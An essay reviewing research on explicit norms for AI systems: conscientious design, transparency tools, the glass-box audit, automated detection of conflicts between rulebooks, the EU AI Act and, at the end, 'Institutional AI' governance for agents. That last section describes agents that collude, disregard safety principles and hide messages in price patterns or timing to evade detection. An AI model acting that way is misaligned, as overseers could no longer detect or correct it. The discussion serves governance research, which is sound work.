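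The discount also distorts the other indicator. If 7,280 passengers still buy late, their share of sales drops from 14% to 10.4%, although nobody has lost any freedom to change plans. A website fault could push the figure up by forcing people to buy at the station. The indicator also leaves out returns, which the five-minute norm covers, so it would look normal even if every refund failed.

Noriega and colleagues have a partial answer. Stakeholders who think the measures miss something can add observable features, and assessment and revision continue for as long as the system runs. For example, the railway could add income per seat, and passengers could add the share of refunds that arrive on time. The acceptability assessment also lets people report that a value is failing even when the agreed figures look good. These sensible safeguards help more with faults that somebody notices than with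 faults that nobody has thought to measure or that the victims do not know about.

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a paper on algorithms for assigning students to schools, notes that even when stakeholders agree on important values, it is hard to predict whether a technology that supports a value in theory will uphold it in practice. This is a reason to measure after deployment, as conscientious design requires, and to treat the first set of indicators as a guess.

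### Consensus and the owner's last word

The 2023 paper assumes that stakeholders can agree on the values, the goals, how to measure them and how to combine the results. That is a lot to assume of a railway, its engineers, thousands of passengers and competing travel agencies, because passengers want lower fares while agencies want higher margins.

The approach does not assume that everyone holds the same values. Each stakeholder keeps a personal set of measures and priorities, and the consensus covers only those built into the system. According to the 2022 paper, when the overall result is unsatisfactory, people can usually reach a compromise by changing how they combine the values, simplifying the measurements or relaxing the thresholds. But relaxing a threshold can turn a failure into a pass without improving anything. If the railway accepted 50% occupancy, the invented month above would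 pass with the same empty seats. Designers could at least record every threshold change and the reason for it, so that others could tell whether the service had improved or the standard had dropped.

If no compromise emerges, the owner "has the last word". Noriega and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the owner is responsible for commissioning and running the system. They also say that the system's success depends on its users, whose values take precedence when stakeholders evaluate and update it. The owner still decides whether to release the new version. Users can therefore put pressure on an owner by leaving, but only if they have an alternative, which passengers on the only railway line into a town do not.

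This is hard to reconcile with the League of Legends case, in which the complaint was that the company decided. Conscientious design would help, because players would take part in interpreting "fun" and could see which measures the company used, but the company could still overrule them. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) describes top-down design as the prevailing approach for digital institutions, and conscientious design moderates that approach without replacing it.

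Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources suggests a stronger role for users. One of her principles for lasting institutions is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Poblet and Sierra judged uHelp against her principles and found that the version they studied had no way to make rules collectively or resolve conflicts. They planned to let members propose norms, check them for conflicts with existing ones, argue over them and vote. Their example is a reciprocity norm that would limit members to one request a month if they had received help more than five times in three months without volunteering. A community of parents could reasonably vote on that. A railway could not put every rule to a vote because it has investors and safety duties, but it could give passengers a binding say over some rules, such as those on refunds.

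### Values that are not states of the world

Some values concern how people treat one another, whatever the outcome. If a travel agency cancels a passenger's ticket without letting her explain, it has wronged her even if she gets a full refund and catches the next train. A method that scores states of the world may miss this wrong. Noriega and colleagues admit in a footnote that some of their heuristics together amount to "a weak form of consequentialism", the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. They limit this commitment by equating values with goals only within a particular system, and only where its stakeholders agree.

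The institutional state can include facts about how an outcome came about, which weakens the objection. Easyrider could record "cancelled without a hearing" as a fact, forbid it with a norm and set the aspiration level at zero cases. The designers would then have to choose an aggregation function that did not let high occupancy make up for unfair cancellations. The framework can therefore accommodate a fair procedure, but only if somebody insists on it at the start.

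Motives are harder to include. A passenger may care whether the agency's apology was sincere, but the agency is an opaque agent, so the institution can check only that the apology arrived. The paper presents its method as a way to design particular systems, "not a general solution" to value alignment.

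## What do explicit norms offer to transparency research, auditing and regulation?

Conscientious design gives owners, engineers and users a part in choosing the rules. Auditors and regulators usually have to examine a system that other people have already built. At Bath, Padget and De Vos approach this problem by making the rules readable, while Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou worked on making a machine's own decisions visible.

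### The Bath connection

Padget is on the management team of the doctoral centre ART-AI and leads its theme on innovations in AI technologies. De Vos directs the centre's training. ART-AI's *Economic and Societal Impact* describes its intended graduates as "specialists with perspectives", experts in one discipline who also understand the wider issues that AI raises.

Bryson, an AI researcher known for her arguments about who is responsible for robots, taught at Bath until she moved to the Hertie School in Berlin in 2020. In *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, her doctoral student Theodorou (2019) developed tools that show people how a robot chooses its actions. Bryson and Stephen Payne supervised the thesis, not Padget. Bryson also had a small role in the Bath PhD of Tingting Li, whom Padget and De Vos supervised. In her thesis, *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating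 Institutions*, Li (2014) thanks Bryson for examining her "transfer", a progress assessment partway through a PhD.

Padget does not appear to have written a paper with Bryson or Theodorou. Their work is linked by a shared university and overlapping questions, and more closely by their co-authors. Virginia Dignum worked with Padget and others on *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues), which discusses conflicting rules, and later with Theodorou on the "glass box" proposal described below. De Vos and Theodorou both contributed to a 2025 paper on human-AI value alignment.

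### Seeing the decision and seeing the standard

Theodorou considers a system transparent if people can ask at any time for an accurate account of its current state. His tool ABOD3 shows in real time how a robot chooses its actions. In three studies of human-robot interaction, participants who had this information saw the robots as less human-like and adjusted their expectations and trust.

In a further study, participants rode in a virtual-reality car that had to crash into one of two human-looking characters. The driver was a human, a self-driving car that gave no explanation, or a self-driving car that afterwards reported which characteristics had influenced its choice, such as a character's demographic background. Participants who received the report saw the car as significantly more mechanical and utilitarian. The results also suggested that people find it harder to forgive a machine-like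 system than a human or a more human-like machine. If so, people might judge a manufacturer less harshly when it discloses less, which is a reason to require disclosure.

Passengers learned from the report how the car had decided, but they still needed a standard for judging the decision. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving concluded that, in an unavoidable accident, a car must not choose between people by personal features such as age or sex. If the car reported that it had chosen its victim by age, an institution with that norm could record a violation. Without the report, the institution would receive only a "collision" event, which would not show whether age had played a part. An auditor therefore needs both the rule and some evidence of how the car decided.

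### The glass box

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and Dignum, 2019) proposes a way to check a system without inspecting its internal workings. People first interpret a value as norms, and the norms as requirements precise enough to test. A monitor then checks the system's inputs and outputs against those requirements.

For example, a lender might interpret fairness as equal treatment of men and women. It could require that the model's input data contain no field for sex, and that approval rates for men and women with similar incomes differ by no more than two percentage points. The second requirement matters because the model might infer sex from a first name.

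Like the glass box, Padget's monitors treat the system as an opaque agent. The main difference is that the glass box surrounds one system, whereas an institution keeps a record of many participants and of what each has the power, permission or duty to do. An archive needs that record to detect a late file, because a file can be late only if someone borrowed it earlier. The glass box, however, can check information that never appears as an action, such as the fields in a loan application.

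### Who answers for a violation

Bryson helped to write the *Principles of Robotics*, which the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published in 2011. The principles state that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue against making AI systems legal persons, partly because people could use them to shield themselves from liability. In his thesis, Theodorou also argues against giving intelligent systems any moral status, and calls for policies that distribute responsibility and attribute accountability.

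This view affects how to read an institution's log. In the data loan, the log records the bot as the violator, and the bot loses its power to borrow. Losing it does not hurt the bot, and its owner might register another. The archive could instead grant a bot the power to borrow only when a named person or company has accepted responsibility for it, and apply the ban to every bot registered to that party. The log would then identify somebody who can pay, explain or change the software.

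### When two rulebooks disagree

The party responsible may find that obeying one set of rules means breaking another. Li gives the example of international students in the UK. In March 2011 the Home Secretary announced student visa changes, including a cut in the hours these students could work, but a university studentship might require a minimum number of teaching hours. If that minimum is above the visa limit, the student has to break one of the rules.

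Li's thesis describes a way to find such problems automatically. The same sequence of events runs through an InstAL model of each institution, and a program compares the results. In a weak conflict, a fact such as a permission is true in one institution and false in another. In a strong conflict, one institution obliges someone to do what another does not permit.

A second program proposes repairs. It treats each conflict as an outcome to avoid and revises the institution with the lower precedence by adding or removing conditions in its rules. It searches for the fewest changes that remove the conflicts. This extends the learning method of Corapi and colleagues from one institution to several, and the program generates its own examples from the conflicts it finds.

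Li demonstrates the method on an invented example with a realm, a lord and a castle. The castle's rules permit and oblige men over 16 to serve in the army, which produces four conflicts for a man called Tom. The proposed repair adds one condition to each of two rules, exempting any man who is an only son. To resolve a fifth conflict, over whether the castle may go to war, the program deletes the condition that the castle must be under attack. The castle may then fight whenever a higher authority demands it.

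Both repairs work, but the second removes what might be the rule's most important safeguard. The program counts every edit equally, whatever its effect on people. Li notes that several repairs can tie for the fewest edits, and that choosing between them requires more criteria. Li also points out that deleting all the rules would remove every conflict, since nothing could then become permitted or obligatory. An auditor should therefore treat the program's output as a list of options for the people who own the rules.

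The search can also become very large. Li gives this upper limit for the number of possible counts-as rules, called generation rules in the formal model:

|G| ≤ |E_inst| × |E_ex + E_inst| × (2|F|)^(d−1) × 2^(mn)

The first term is the number of institutional events a rule could produce, and the second is the number of events that could trigger it. The third covers the rule's other conditions, where F is the set of fluents and d is the number of items in the rule's condition part, including the trigger. The last covers the ways to link m variables in the rule's result to n variables in its conditions. In an institution with 20 fluents, each extra condition multiplies the limit by 40, because it could require any one of the fluents to be true or to be false. The search always ends, but long rules make it much slower.

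### Facebook between two laws

Li also models a real dispute involving both an operator's rules and the law. EU privacy law allowed Facebook's Irish subsidiary to send personal data to another country only with adequate protection. US surveillance law required American companies to cooperate in collecting data.

The model has one institution, or set of rules, for Facebook and one for each law. A "bridge" translates an event in one institution into events in the others, so the original institutions can stay separate. When Facebook handles a request from the US National Security Agency for a user's data, the bridge translates it into an export request under EU law and a collection request under US law. Each law can then change what Facebook may or must do.

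The outcome depends on whether Bob's data would be adequately protected:

| | Protection inadequate | Protection adequate |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | Ends Facebook's permission to share | Leaves the permission alone |
| US surveillance law | Grants permission and obliges Facebook to share | Grants permission and obliges Facebook to share |
| Result for Facebook | Weak and strong conflict | No conflict between the two laws |

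When one rule starts a permission and another ends it at the same moment, the model treats the permission as ended. The final state would therefore not show that the two laws had conflicted. Li's program detects the conflict because it checks which permissions and obligations the rules start and end at each step.

### The meaning of "adequate"

In the model, adequate protection is a single fact that is either true or false, but real law is rarely so clear-cut. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal language as open-textured, meaning that general terms have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes a lorry, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle. A programmer who formalises the rule has to decide about bicycles in advance, perhaps without the authority to decide, and the program then applies that decision to everyone.

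The Facebook case shows how much can depend on one such decision. In 2013 the Irish data protection authority found that the Irish subsidiaries of Facebook and Apple were not breaking EU law by sharing data with the NSA. It relied on Safe Harbour, a European Commission decision that treated participating American companies as offering adequate protection. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice declared Safe Harbour invalid. Li's model belongs in the right-hand column of the table on the Irish authority's reading, but the court's judgment removed the basis for putting it there.

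A formal rule would not have settled this argument, but anyone who could read the model would have seen that the conflict between the two laws depended on one fact, and could have asked who had set it and on what grounds. An auditor could also run the model with that fact set each way and report which verdicts changed. A trained system that approves or refuses data transfers also has to separate acceptable transfers from unacceptable ones, but its critics would have more trouble finding out where it does so.

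This defence works only if users can get a rule changed by challenging it. A company could encode the interpretation that suits it, apply it thousands of times a day and leave users to discover the problem. Publishing the rule helps those users much more if they can appeal to someone who can correct it. For the most disputed terms, it may be better for the program to refer the case to a person.

### Rules about rules

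A rulebook can break the law even if nobody who follows it faces a conflict. In *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (2015), King, Li and colleagues, including Padget and De Vos, address this by arranging institutions in tiers, so that each set of rules can be checked against the one above. The rules in the upper tier govern what the lower tier may permit, forbid or require.

Suppose a data-protection law requires every archive to make borrowers delete their copies within 30 days of returning a dataset, but one archive's lending rules don't cover copies. An auditor could run three events through both tiers: a bot borrows the records, the bot returns them, and 30 days pass. The archive's model would show no violation, because the bot has met its only obligation, but the upper tier would show a violation by the archive for not obliging the bot to delete its copies. The auditor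 could discover this before any real bot borrowed anything, and the archive could fix it by adding a rule.

The check would not establish that borrowers actually delete their copies, which the archive cannot observe.

### Regulators and standards

Regulators often start from broad principles. Noriega and colleagues' 2021 article on conscientious design relates the method to principles from the EU and from the IEEE, an international engineering association. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements, including technical robustness, privacy and accountability. By the article's definitions, robustness belongs mainly under thoroughness, privacy under mindfulness and accountability under responsibility. This mapping cannot show that a system complies, because compliance depends on the particular norms and thresholds chosen under each heading.

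The EU's AI Act has more specific duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These duties include keeping automatic logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act does not require anyone to write norms in a formal language, but a log is more useful to an inspector who can check it against a written rule. Companies could use the delay to prepare such rules.

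Technical standards will fill in much of the detail, and Padget has some involvement in standards work. A University of Bath project record, *EPSRC - IAA - CEN Working Group meeting in Vienna August 2025*, lists him as principal investigator, with EPSRC funding from 22 July to 30 August 2025. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, helps to prepare standards for the AI Act, but it also covers many other products and services, and the record does not identify the working group or its subject.

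The University of Bath says Padget gave evidence to Parliament on 26 March 2025, but does not name the committee or the topic. The evidence may not have been about AI governance, since two months earlier he and colleagues had published a paper on whether the energy sector needs data-sharing infrastructure.

### Institutions for AI agents

AI safety researchers have now taken an interest in electronic institutions, the tradition to which Padget's early auction work belongs. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour once AI models act as agents. A model may acquire goals its developers did not intend, or disregard its safety principles when they conflict with a goal. Agents that behave well individually may also collude.

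Their proposal is a "governance graph", a mathematical description of who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Like Padget and his co-authors, they place explicit norms outside the agent and monitor it while it runs, but they put more emphasis on incentives. A deontic sensor leaves the choice to the agent, whereas the governance graph is meant to make compliance the agent's best option.

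Whether a fine deters collusion depends on the chance of being caught as well as on the size of the fine. Suppose a pricing agent that cares only about money gains £100 by colluding with a competitor, and the fine is £500. Colluding loses it money on average if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking price patterns or in the timing of their actions. If hidden messages cut the chance of detection to 10%, the fine would have to exceed £1,000 to deter the agent.
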